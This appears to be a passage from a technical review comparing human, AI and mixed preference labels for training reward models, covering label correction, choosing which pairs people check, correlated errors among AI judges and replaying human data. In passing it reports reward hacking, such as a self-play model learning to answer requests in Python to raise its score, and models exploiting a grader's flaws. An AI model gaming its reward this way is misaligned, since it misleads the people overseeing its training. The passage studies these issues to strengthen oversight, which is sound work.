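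Inconsistency among human annotators is a weaker reason to replace them with AI. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed written definitions lead to consistent labels across models and human annotators, so better instructions may solve part of the problem. The paper also cites earlier arguments that disagreement between annotators can be informative. When reasonable people differ about what is harmful, an AI judge that always gives the same verdict hides that disagreement.

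### Whether labels on one objective restrain the other

Human helpfulness labels can limit the effect of errors in a safety score when those errors make answers less helpful, as needless refusals do. They offer little protection against errors that leave answers equally helpful or make them more helpful. Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic tested how helpfulness and harmlessness relate, using human labels for both. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reward models trained only on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless answer, as did models trained only on harmlessness labels at picking the more helpful one. On the prompts in that test, training on helpfulness labels alone would push a model towards harmful answers.

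Training for harmlessness can also make a model less helpful. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B and reported a 40% improvement in harmlessness with a 9% fall in helpfulness. The model also showed signs of collapse, which the paper attributes to training on a small model's low-quality revisions. In *HRLAIF* (2024), adding harmlessness labels to a system that already had helpfulness labels reduced toxic output but made the model somewhat less helpful.

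Mu and colleagues came closest to testing the restraint directly. They removed the human-trained helpfulness score on safety-related prompts, so the reward there came only from the AI-graded rules. The share of safe requests that the model answered fell from 93.7% to 91.3%, and the share of answers free of unsafe content hardly changed. The drop in answered requests would be expected if the helpfulness score had been preventing needless refusals, but it is small enough to be chance. The test could also have missed any flaw in the grader that the model had learned to exploit, because the human-trained score still applied to all other prompts and the researchers measured the results with the grader's own statements.

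In another run, adding the AI-graded rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels raised the share of safe requests answered from 75.3% to 91.7%. The human labels had encouraged needless refusals, and the rules corrected this error because they measured such refusals.

All of these experiments used a fixed grader or a fixed set of labels. A direct test of drift would need to vary the number of human helpfulness labels and then have people judge harmlessness over several rounds, and none did this. The evidence is better for putting a few human labels on the objective that the AI grades. Mu and colleagues got an F1 of 81.5 when they used 518 human-labelled safety answers as ordinary training data, and 94.1 when they used the 518 labels in the gold set to refine the grader's instructions. Different people labelled the two sets, and the second method also used thousands of synthetic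 answers, so the labels do not account for the whole difference.

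## Experiments comparing human, AI and mixed preference labels

To find out whether human labels are worth their cost, researchers should change only who labels the pairs, and keep the prompts, answers, number of pairs, training method and test the same. Otherwise, a reward model trained on human labels may do better only because its prompts were more like those in the test. Researchers should also compare a mixture of human and AI labels with its human labels alone. If a model trained on 1,000 human labels and 10,000 AI labels beats one trained on only the 10,000 AI labels, a model trained on only the 1,000 human labels might do just as well as the mixture.

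AI labels are much cheaper than human labels, so comparing equal numbers of each is not always appropriate. A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few human labels or many AI ones, and the AI labels could be the better choice even if each one is less useful.

In the best-known early comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained some models with human labels and others with AI labels. Human raters found the two about equally good at summarising and at helpful dialogue. Later experiments have looked more closely at mixtures, and adding AI labels to human ones without any correction often achieves little.

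### Relabelling 155,577 human votes

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, came close to the ideal design. They took 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of answers from different models, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs. Its labels matched the users' votes on 68.1% of the pairs.

That seemingly low figure does not show that the AI judge was worse than the voters. Suppose one answer in each pair is really better, the voters and the judge each pick it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would then agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs.

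Driss and colleagues trained reward models with half a billion parameters on 45,000 human-labelled pairs, on 110,000 AI-labelled pairs, and on both sets together. They tested the models on 547 other Arena votes, all on prompts that called for expert knowledge. The model trained only on human labels did best and the one trained only on AI labels did worst, so adding the AI labels to the human ones did not help. This suggests that the AI judge's mistakes were more frequent or more systematic than the voters', since its larger set of labels should otherwise have produced a better model.

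The researchers compared the models by their loss, which may have exaggerated the difference because loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A single judge applies much the same standard to every pair, so a reward model can learn to predict its labels more confidently than it could predict the votes of many people. If 70% of users prefer the first answer, a reward model that gives this answer a 70% chance has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it a 95% chance has an average loss of 0.93, although both pick the same answer.

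Driss and colleagues then give the pairs different weights. Each pair's weight starts at one and multiplies its loss during training. The researchers train a reward model, measure its loss on 3,000 human-labelled expert comparisons, and calculate how that loss would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more or less. They adjust the weights accordingly and repeat.

With these learned weights, the AI-labelled set came much closer to the human-labelled set, and the mixture beat both. All three weighted runs used the same 3,000 human labels, so the mixture's advantage suggests that the AI labels contained useful information. But even the AI-labelled set depended on human judgement, because human labels determined its weights. The test was also small, and the researchers saw signs that the weights had partly overfitted to the 3,000 comparisons.

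A developer could instead add those human labels to the training set rather than use them to learn weights. Driss and colleagues compared the two uses on science, mathematics and coding questions, starting from 33,000 human votes. However many extra labels there were, the best result came from using 250 of them to learn weights and training on the rest. If that pattern holds for AI-labelled data, a few hundred human labels could be enough for a developer to work out which AI labels to trust.

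They also analysed a simplified case in which a labeller is right about half of all inputs and makes a consistent error of size δ on the rest. If the learner can find and train on the subset of the data that gives the lowest loss on a few correctly labelled examples, its error shrinks to zero as the data grow. If it trains on everything and then fine-tunes on those same correct examples, an error of at least some constant times δ² remains. This is encouraging because larger samples alone do not remove a systematic error like this one. But the method needs good labels to select. The weights it gives to examples cannot be negative, so they can reduce the influence of a wrong label but not reverse it. If a judge were wrong about every question on wool, the method would have no correct labels on that topic to keep.

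### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, used human labels to correct the training loss. They worked with image generators, which learn from pairs of pictures made from the same prompt. In their main experiments, people labelled 1,250 pairs and an AI model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labelled another 3,750. The corrected loss is

The combined loss is the average loss on all pairs, using AI labels, plus the average, over the human-labelled pairs, of the loss with the human label minus the loss with the AI label.

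The second part uses the pairs with both human and AI labels to measure how much the AI labels distort the loss. If those pairs are a random sample, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss that human labels on every pair would give. Researchers can correct an AI judge's test scores in a similar way.

The correction has the same effect as changing the labels on the human-checked pairs. Let z be the human label and g the AI label, with 1 meaning that the second picture is better and 0 that the first is. If n of the N pairs have human labels, the new target for each of these n pairs is

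g + (N/n)(z − g).

Here N/n is 4. When both labels are 1, the target is 1, as usual. When the AI label is 1 and the human label is 0, the target is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3. The model learns much more strongly from a mistake that a person has caught because that mistake represents about three others that nobody checked.

This makes each human label very influential. With 1,200 human labels and 98,000 AI labels, N/n is about 83, so one careless label could do considerable damage. The loss on a pair with a negative target also has no minimum, so training could keep lowering it by making the model ever more certain. Short training runs probably limited this problem. Pham and colleagues trained the smaller image generator, SD1.5, for 1,000 steps and the larger one, SDXL, for 100.

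The table gives their results on two datasets, FiFA and HPDv2. The scores come from PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like a picture.

| Generator and dataset | 1,250 human | 5,000 human | 1,250 human + 3,750 AI, ordinary DPO | Same labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | 21.88 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 22.57 | 22.84 | 22.61 | 22.83 |
| SD1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 |
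| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.53 | 22.52 | 22.55 |

On FiFA, a quarter of the human labels with the correction worked about as well as all of them. HPDv2 is a weaker test because 5,000 human labels did little or no better there than 1,250, so the extra human labels added almost nothing for AI labels to replace.

Pham and colleagues also trained SD1.5 on a fixed set of about 1,200 human labels and varying numbers of AI labels. With ordinary DPO, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs, then fell to 21.70 with 38,000 and 21.69 with 98,000, both below the 21.76 achieved with human labels alone. With the correction, the score was 21.96 with 38,000 AI-labelled pairs and 21.89 with 98,000. These differences are small, but they suggest that a fixed set of human labels loses influence as a developer adds uncorrected AI labels.

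Adding more human labels at the same time did not prevent the decline. When the researchers kept the human share at 25% and increased the total from 5,000 pairs to 100,000, ordinary DPO's score rose from 21.71 to 21.79, then fell to 21.70. They suggest that the larger sets contained proportionally more unreliable preferences, so keeping the percentage of human labels fixed did not keep the quality of the data constant.

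One result does not fit the explanation that the method extracts useful information from AI labels. The researchers replaced Qwen, which agreed with people about 80% of the time, with CLIP, an older model that agreed only about 50% of the time. At that rate, the AI labels should add nothing, and the corrected method should score the same as human labels alone. Its score was within 0.04 points of theirs in three of the four combinations of generator and dataset. With SD1.5 on FiFA, however, it scored 21.90, nearly as high as with Qwen and well above the 21.76 from human labels alone. That gain evidently came from some other effect of the changed loss.

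In the version most relevant to self-rewarding training, the generator labelled the unlabelled pairs itself. The correction raised the score on FiFA slightly, from 21.79 to 21.84 for SD1.5 and from 22.60 to 22.62 for SDXL. Pham and colleagues explain that it might fail if the judge has already trained on the human labels, because the judge will then agree with them and z − g will be close to zero even when it is wrong about other pairs. A developer who wants human labels to correct a self-rewarding judge therefore has to keep some of them out of its training. The correction also depends on the human-labelled pairs resembling the rest, which they stop doing when a language model's answers change from round to round.

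Researchers can also expand a set of human labels without using an AI judge. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs and made small random changes to a language model's numerical representations of the answers, assuming that people's preference between the two answers would stay the same. They report better reward models than they got by generating and labelling new text. The extra pairs repeat the original human verdicts in slightly different forms, so the reward model cannot learn from them about a kind of question that nobody labelled.

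### Human examples that guide an AI labeller

Human labels can also improve AI labels while the AI is producing them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this on the largest scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of them containing text written by models, and used a much smaller gold set to decide which labels to trust. In each of eight rounds, the process was as follows:

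1. People carefully label some pairs and add them to the gold set.
2. The researchers train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair, they find similar pairs that nobody has checked, taking more of them if the reward model was wrong or unsure.
4. Several AI models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs and their human labels in the prompt as examples.

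The number of similar pairs in step 3 depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice. If p is 0.5 or less, the researchers take eight pairs. Otherwise they take 8(1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.95.

Suppose a person prefers answer A to the wool question, but the reward model gives a higher score to answer B, which suggests a hot rinse. The system then finds eight pairs with similar prompts, perhaps about silk or cashmere. The AI labellers see the person's choice before they judge these pairs, so one human label can influence many AI labels. This works only if the labellers draw the right lesson from the example, in this case that hot water damages delicate fibres.

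After the eight rounds, Liu and colleagues processed the remaining millions of pairs without further human input. They trained a second reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it with the first reward model and the AI labellers to filter the data. They also tried reversing the labels on rejected pairs. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, they agreed with 71% and 60%.

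The separate results for the two reward models give a rough comparison of human and AI labels. Used alone, the model trained on human-checked labels reached 84% and 88%, while the one trained on AI labels reached 78% and 79%. The model trained on human-checked labels was the better filter, even though the AI labellers had seen human examples.

The final training set had 26 million pairs, of which people fully checked fewer than 500,000, according to Liu and colleagues. Their annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests a total closer to 100,000, or less than half a per cent of the final set. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data averaged 85.8% across seven tests, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Quantity alone did not produce this gain, since adding 12 million unfiltered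 pairs in an earlier version of the project did not improve on the initial reward model.

To see which parts of the process mattered, the researchers ran an ablation with three main results:

- Filtering with AI labels alone added 0.1 points to the average score, which could be chance.
- Filtering with human labels added 2.3 points over the starting model.
- Putting similar gold examples in the AI labellers' prompts added 0.9 points over plain AI labelling.

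The gains are not all measured against the same baseline, so they cannot be added together. They come from only the first of eight rounds, because running all eight for each variant would have taken too long. A one-round test cannot show whether guided AI labels improve as the gold set grows, or whether a mistake in an early example spreads to later labels. All the answers came from existing datasets, so these experiments test the accuracy of a judge, not the drift of a model that writes new answers.

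### What annotators had to work with

The 2.3-point gain from human filtering depended heavily on how people labelled the pairs. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The starting reward model had an average score of 71.0.

The gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. This may only reflect a difference between the three sets, since models trained on them had differed by up to 0.6 points before the relabelling. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw an AI-written description of the task and instructions for judging it, and 3.2 points under the full procedure, which allowed search engines and advanced language models.

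The largest step, 2.1 points, came when people could use tools, including AI. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run code to test whether it worked. For questions with fairly definite answers, an AI model had often marked each answer correct or incorrect before a person read it. The person made the final decision, and the researchers count the result as a human label, though it would be just as accurate to call it a joint human-AI label.

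In the ablation, unaided people added 0.4 points and plain AI labels added 0.1, a difference too small to support a strong conclusion about either. Assisted people did much better than both, but their search and code tools gave them information that was not in the two answers. An AI labeller with the same tools would have been a fairer comparison than the plain AI filter.

The researchers also tried several ways of labelling the gold set again and measured how often the new labels matched the original ones.

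| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI and people | 87% | 77% |
| AI and people, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

People without tools did better than AI alone on both objective and subjective questions, with a much larger lead on the subjective ones. Adding AI help raised their agreement by six points on objective questions but only one on subjective questions, as would be expected if the tools mainly helped people find facts. But the original labels also came from people with AI tools, so the test favours methods that use such tools. The AI labellers may also have learned the habits of this team of fewer than 20 annotators from the gold examples.

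The procedure also narrowed the range of human judgement in the data. Annotators followed AI-written criteria for each pair, prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs they could not decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail to capture minority preferences. It probably produced cleaner labels, but a reward model trained on them will have learned little about questions where reasonable people disagree.

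### Why the results disagree

Huang and colleagues found that replacing human seed labels with GPT-4o's lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Driss and colleagues found a clear advantage for human labels, while Liu and colleagues found that unaided people did only slightly better than AI. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the people, the AI judges and the tests.

Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on each of several public datasets, and their results show how much a comparison of the datasets can depend on the test.

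| Dataset | Source of labels | Average of seven tests | Test of Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 100,000 votes | Website users | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators | 68.2% | 65.5% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 68.8% | 64.4% |

Arena votes were best at predicting other Arena votes but worst on average, where the paid annotators' labels were almost level with GPT-4's. The prompts and answers differ between these datasets, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the labels. Still, a researcher who tested only on Arena votes would conclude that human labels were clearly better, while the average favors GPT-4's labels over the users' votes.

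Driss and colleagues also found that human labels from one group may be of little use for predicting another's. They trained a reward model on all 155,577 Arena votes and tested it on science, mathematics and coding pairs labelled by qualified annotators or checked against known solutions. Its loss was 0.663, only slightly better than the 0.693 from giving every answer a 50% chance. Applying learned weights to the votes, without changing any of them, reduced the loss to 0.557, so many of the votes evidently contained relevant information that other votes had obscured.

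The results also depend on the strength of the AI judge, so they may date quickly. Liu and colleagues' early labellers included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost kept the researchers from using the newest reasoning models at scale. They found that AI models were already more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and coding. A stronger judge with tools might therefore gain far more than 0.1 points from filtering on such questions. There is less reason to expect this on subjective questions, where better fact-checking does not settle what people prefer.

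An AI judge can also distort the final comparison. SDXL trained with Pham and colleagues' correction scored 22.83 on PickScore, and SDXL trained entirely on human labels scored 22.84. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the two models' output, it preferred the corrected model's pictures about 57% of the time for overall quality and visual appeal, and the other model's about 27% to 31%. People did not judge these comparisons, so it is unclear whether Gemini's choices reflect a real improvement that PickScore did not capture or some preferences it shares with the AI that labelled the training data.

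Liu and colleagues recognised a similar problem with their seven tests, most of which rely on synthetic or automatic labels, so they also compared their 8-billion-parameter model with fresh human judgements. They found 81.2% agreement, against 74.3% for GPT-4o, which supports their claim that the whole process worked. They did not run the same check on each step of the ablation, so the gains of 0.1, 0.9 and 2.3 points were measured only on tests that mostly lack human labels.

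## Experiments on choosing which examples humans label

When people can label only a small share of the data, developers usually give them the items that an AI labeller has most likely got wrong. Researchers report large savings from this approach, but mostly in experiments where no person labelled anything new. It also tends to miss mistakes that the models make confidently.

### How RLTHF selects pairs

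Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, give a detailed example, whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. A reward model trained on imperfect labels mostly learns the patterns that many labels share, so a label that conflicts with those patterns is more likely to be wrong. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every preference pair, using a short description of the task and of what makes a good answer.
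2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, they subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one, and rank the pairs by this reward gap. A negative gap means that the reward model disputes GPT-4o's label.
4. They find two points where the ranked curve bends sharply. Labels above the upper bend (the "elbow") are mostly right, and labels below the lower bend (the "knee") are much less reliable.
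5. They automatically reverse the labels that the reward model disputes most strongly. If the elbow is at a gap of +3, these are the labels with gaps below −3. People label the pairs just above that point.
6. They combine the human labels with the AI labels that have the largest gaps, train a new reward model on them, rank all the pairs again and repeat.

Two settings control the training set in step 6. The amplification ratio is the number of times each human label appears in the set, normally four. The back-off ratio sets how far the cut-off for AI labels is above the knee, so a higher ratio drops more of the doubtful labels. This ratio started at 60% and fell to 10% in later rounds.

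The researchers ran these steps on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, so a quarter is about 40,000. Each round added about 1,600 human labels, and six rounds covered 24% of the quarter, or 6% of the full dataset.

### What the human labels added

With targeted human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With labels on 7% of TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers report that each targeted label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly chosen one on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, which implies that the random labels added only about one point in total on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR.

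An ablation with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller shows how much the method depends on its other parts. These are the accuracies after five rounds:

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The loop barely improved without human labels, even though it dropped doubtful AI labels. Targeted human labels also had almost no effect when the researchers neither repeated them nor dropped doubtful AI labels.

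This makes the comparison with random labels hard to interpret. As the researchers describe it, that baseline replaced some AI labels with human ones, with no amplification or back-off. It gained about as little as the targeted labels did without those two steps. Without a control run that repeats randomly chosen human labels four times and drops the same doubtful AI labels, we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from choosing which examples humans label.

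The researchers also used the labels to train a 3-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table shows how often its answers beat those of the same model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels beat a full set of human labels on both datasets, but only by 2.4 and 2.1 points. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so these leads suggest an advantage but don't establish it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

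### Whose labels they were

The paper's appendix shows that whenever the method required a human label, the researchers used one already in the dataset rather than collecting a new one. They had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that differed from its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The edited labels were the ground truth for all the experiments, presumably including the accuracy tests.

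The 89.6% therefore measures agreement with labels that a reward model had already made more consistent. Huang and colleagues' reward model reached only 70.5% on HH-RLHF after training on all the human labels. Although the two experiments used different models and data, edited labels are probably much easier to predict.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues edited the labels because, they argue, the originals contain many mistakes, which get mixed up with the hard pairs their method selects. DPO on the edited HH-RLHF labels gave a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% on the originals, so the editing seems to have improved the data. But because of the editing, the "all human" row does not show how well the labels people actually gave would perform.

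Real annotators will make mistakes on hard pairs, and an amplification ratio of four repeats each mistake four times. The researchers suggest that people with fewer pairs to label will make fewer errors. That is plausible, but they did not test it, so 6% is probably an optimistic estimate of how much people would have to label.

### Other selection rules

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) adds selected labels to a self-rewarding loop. The model writes eight answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the preferred one. In each of four rounds, GPT-5, with access to the correct answers, checks 300 pairs, including those where the eight answers agree least. Training also uses the model's own labels on the more consistent pairs. This experiment did not use human labels either.

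With Llama-3 8B, the full method beat random selection by up to nine points, but an ablation suggests that selection accounts for only part of that gain.

| Test | Random labels | Selected labels only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.6% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| MATH | 12.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WebInstruct | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

The rest of the gain came from the model's own labels and from new questions that it wrote using verified examples. The researchers did not run the loop without outside labels, so the results do not show whether those labels prevented drift.

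Another rule selects examples on which reward models disagree. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) put 100 small networks on top of one shared model, and each network predicts which of two answers a person would choose. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels.

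The ordinary version collected all its labels on the original model's answers, while the new one kept updating the model and labelling its latest answers. The tenfold saving in labels therefore comes from both fresher answers and better selection. The researchers credit both with large gains but do not give a separate figure for selection. They also used a reward model to simulate the human choices. Their projected thousandfold saving at a million labels extrapolates well beyond the data.

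Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent saving from selecting examples. They tested a rule that picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. With models of up to 7 billion parameters and several AI judges, win rates were no better overall than with random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

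Selection did prevent some severe failures. When Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model for harmlessness with two of the judges, random pairs cut its average accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with the other, with very large variation between runs. Selected pairs left it almost unchanged. These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Asghari and colleagues, because Oh and colleagues selected pairs that the model already separated clearly, while Asghari and colleagues' rule favours pairs that the reward model cannot yet separate.

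A more principled rule estimates how much a new label would teach. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, divides a judge's uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + ignorance about what people think.

More labels reduce only the second part. Suppose a judge predicts an even split on two questions, one with no human labels and the other with ten, split five to five. Total uncertainty is the same for both. But if the judge's prediction is worth about five labels, as Lail estimated on real data, the variance of the estimated split is 2.7 times as large for the unlabelled question, so a new label is more useful there.

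Lail tested the rule on 3,113 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs could go to people for labeling, ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well. Ranking by ignorance beat that simpler rule only in a simulation, which Lail built from the same model of uncertainty as the ranking.

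Choosing examples by uncertainty can also work poorly early in training. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which used HH-RLHF data, uncertainty sampling improved slowly at first and only later caught up with a rule that also spread labels across the data.

The benefit may be even smaller when real people provide the labels, because they are likely to be least consistent on the close calls that these rules often select. In a crowdsourced test in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), no method did better with selected pairs than with random ones. That test was on robot control, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

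### Confident errors that models share

All the rules based on uncertainty or disagreement can miss a mistake that the AI labeller makes consistently, because there may be no sign that the label is wrong. If GPT-4o wrongly prefers a hot rinse in nearly every pair about wool, RLTHF's reward model learns that preference, so these pairs get large positive gaps and nobody checks them. The few pairs in which GPT-4o correctly preferred cool water then look like mistakes, and the method may reverse their labels automatically.

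As their one safeguard, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have the user check a small sample (less than 0.1% of the data) of the pairs with large positive gaps before the first round. This would reveal an AI labeller that had misunderstood the whole task, but an error confined to one topic, such as wool, could easily go unnoticed.

Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. The judges averaged 92% accuracy, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges with that accuracy would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs, so the observed rate is about 5%. A second judge would therefore repeat roughly six in ten of the first judge's mistakes, and a rule that sends only disagreements to people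 would miss them.

On a set of pairs about safety, the same judges were only 71% accurate, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. By the same kind of calculation, a second judge would share about seven in ten of the first one's errors. Weaker open models shared far fewer errors with the leading models, but they also erred about a third of the time, so people checking their disagreements with the leading models would review many labels that were already correct.

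Other models can repeat almost all of a judge's confident errors, which are the errors that matter most here. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 of one judge's confident errors, and on 82 of them the median verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer. A judge's stated confidence may not help identify errors either. In one of Lail's experiments, a judge predicted the results of rolling weighted dice. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the weighting, and 15 when it had nearly complete information and was almost exactly right.

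Xu, Parmar and colleagues tried to find confident errors by looking for unfamiliar questions. Among questions where the model's answers mostly agreed, they selected those least similar to questions it had already answered correctly. In the fourth round, the model had answered 83% to 87% of the selected questions wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when they selected the least consistent items from the same group. The method is useful as a partial solution, but there were many errors to find because the model was weak. It would also miss errors on familiar-looking questions, such as one about washing wool when the model had already correctly answered a similar one about washing cotton.

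Liu and colleagues instead start from human verdicts and retrieve similar pairs, so once a person has found an error the model made confidently, their method can look for similar ones.

### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose an AI judge labels 1,000 pairs and gets 110 wrong. Of these errors, 70 are among 200 doubtful pairs, on which the models disagree or are unsure. The other 40 are among the 800 pairs on which the models confidently agree, and all 40 come from the same mistake about wool. People have time to check 100 pairs.

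| Pairs that people check | Doubtful errors found | Confident errors found | Chance of finding any confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 doubtful | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 doubtful, 20 random confident | 28 | 1 | 65% |
| 60 doubtful, 40 random confident | 21 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 random from all 1,000 | 7 | 4 | 99% |

The numbers of errors found are averages. If each check corrects only one label, it is best to check only doubtful pairs. But even if people checked all 200 of them, the 40 errors about wool would remain, and the next model would learn from them.

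Random checks are useful because one error can reveal a pattern. Someone who finds a wrong label about wool can search for the others. If that search finds all 40 wool errors, the plan with 40 random checks corrects an average of 56 labels, compared with 35 from checking only doubtful pairs. This ignores the time spent searching. If the 40 errors had nothing in common, the same plan would correct only 23.

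In a self-feedback loop, a few random checks per round may be enough to find a mistake. If every round brings 1,000 new pairs with the same mix of errors, 20 random checks of confident pairs per round give a 96% chance of finding the wool mistake by the third round. The model keeps training on the mistake until someone finds it.

The best mixture of random and uncertainty-based sampling depends on how well the models' uncertainty predicts their errors. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, studied estimates of averages, such as a politician's approval rate, and found that sampling by uncertainty can be worse than random sampling when the uncertainty scores are poor. They also proved that, with enough data, a well-chosen mixture is at least as good as either method alone. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted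 Inference via OPAL* (2026), the best mixtures typically gave random sampling a weight of 75%. That figure applies to estimation, and the best weight for training could be quite different.

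## Experiments that return human data to the loop in every round

The model will write different answers in the next round, however carefully developers choose which ones people label in this round. Developers can replay the old human data or pay people to label the new answers. Nearly all the experiments use replay, which costs almost nothing but cannot correct some errors that fresh labels can.

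### Which errors replay and fresh labels can correct

Replay, which means training again on the original human data, counteracts forgetting but provides no evidence against flaws that first appear in later rounds. If the original data include a comparison in which someone preferred a cool rinse to bleach, and several rounds of AI feedback weaken that preference in the model, training on the comparison again will strengthen it. But if the model starts recommending a nonexistent stain remover in round three, no old comparison counts against it because none of the original answers did this. Fresh comparisons can include the new flaw. If 10% of the model's answers now have it, about 36 of 200 fresh comparisons between randomly paired answers will have it in only one of the two answers.

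| Error | Replayed human data | Fresh human labels |
|---|---|---|
| The model forgets something the old data taught | Correct it | Correct it if it shows up in the labelled answers |
| The AI judge starts to overrate a familiar flaw, such as padding | Correct it if old comparisons penalise the flaw | Correct it if raters penalise the flaw |
| The model develops a habit that no old answer has | Mostly miss it | Correct it if raters notice it |
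| The raters are mistaken | Repeat the mistake | Repeat the mistake unless the raters or their instructions change |

Correcting a bad behaviour that emerges in training does not always require new human labels, though. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), Kuba, Gu and colleagues had one model write increasingly difficult requests and answer them, while a reward model scored the answers. In some runs, the model learned to answer most requests in Python, which raised its score but was unhelpful. The researchers then added a second score, which the unchanged starting model gave each exchange using a seven-point checklist. They report that, with this score, training could continue more or less indefinitely. The starting model could evidently already recognise an unhelpful answer. New human labels matter most when no available judge has the knowledge or preference needed to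 detect the error.

Kuba and colleagues' loop also depended on more human judgement than their paper's title suggests. In the main comparison, the rewards came from a Skywork reward model, which Liu and colleagues had trained partly on human-checked labels. The self-play model beat its starting model in 40.6% of comparisons, where about a third would mean no improvement, and a model trained on an existing set of instructions did so in 40.9%. Kuba and colleagues had therefore removed the need for training prompts.

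### A stand-in for a person throughout training

The amplification experiments by Christiano and colleagues are the clearest example of fresh data in every round of a loop, although an algorithm took the person's place. One of their five tasks was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated many times. To find where item 5 ends up after 12 shuffles, the algorithm queried the current model for the item's position after six shuffles, then for where an item starting from that position would be after six more.

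A second model learned to imitate the stand-in. With the current model's help, it answered many more questions to produce the training data. Early in training, the current model's replies were mostly useless, and the stand-in returned a question mark when they were inconsistent or inconclusive. If the second model had trained only on this early work, it would have learned little about combining good replies, so the stand-in had to keep answering questions throughout training.

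During training, the stand-in handled between 6,000 and 24,000 queries, depending on the task. The shuffling task took 7,000, and finding the shortest path through a network took the most. Ordinary supervised learning on the same tasks needed tens of millions of correct answers, roughly a thousand times as many. The stand-in handled far fewer queries because learning to split one of these questions is much easier than learning to answer it. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require far more queries.

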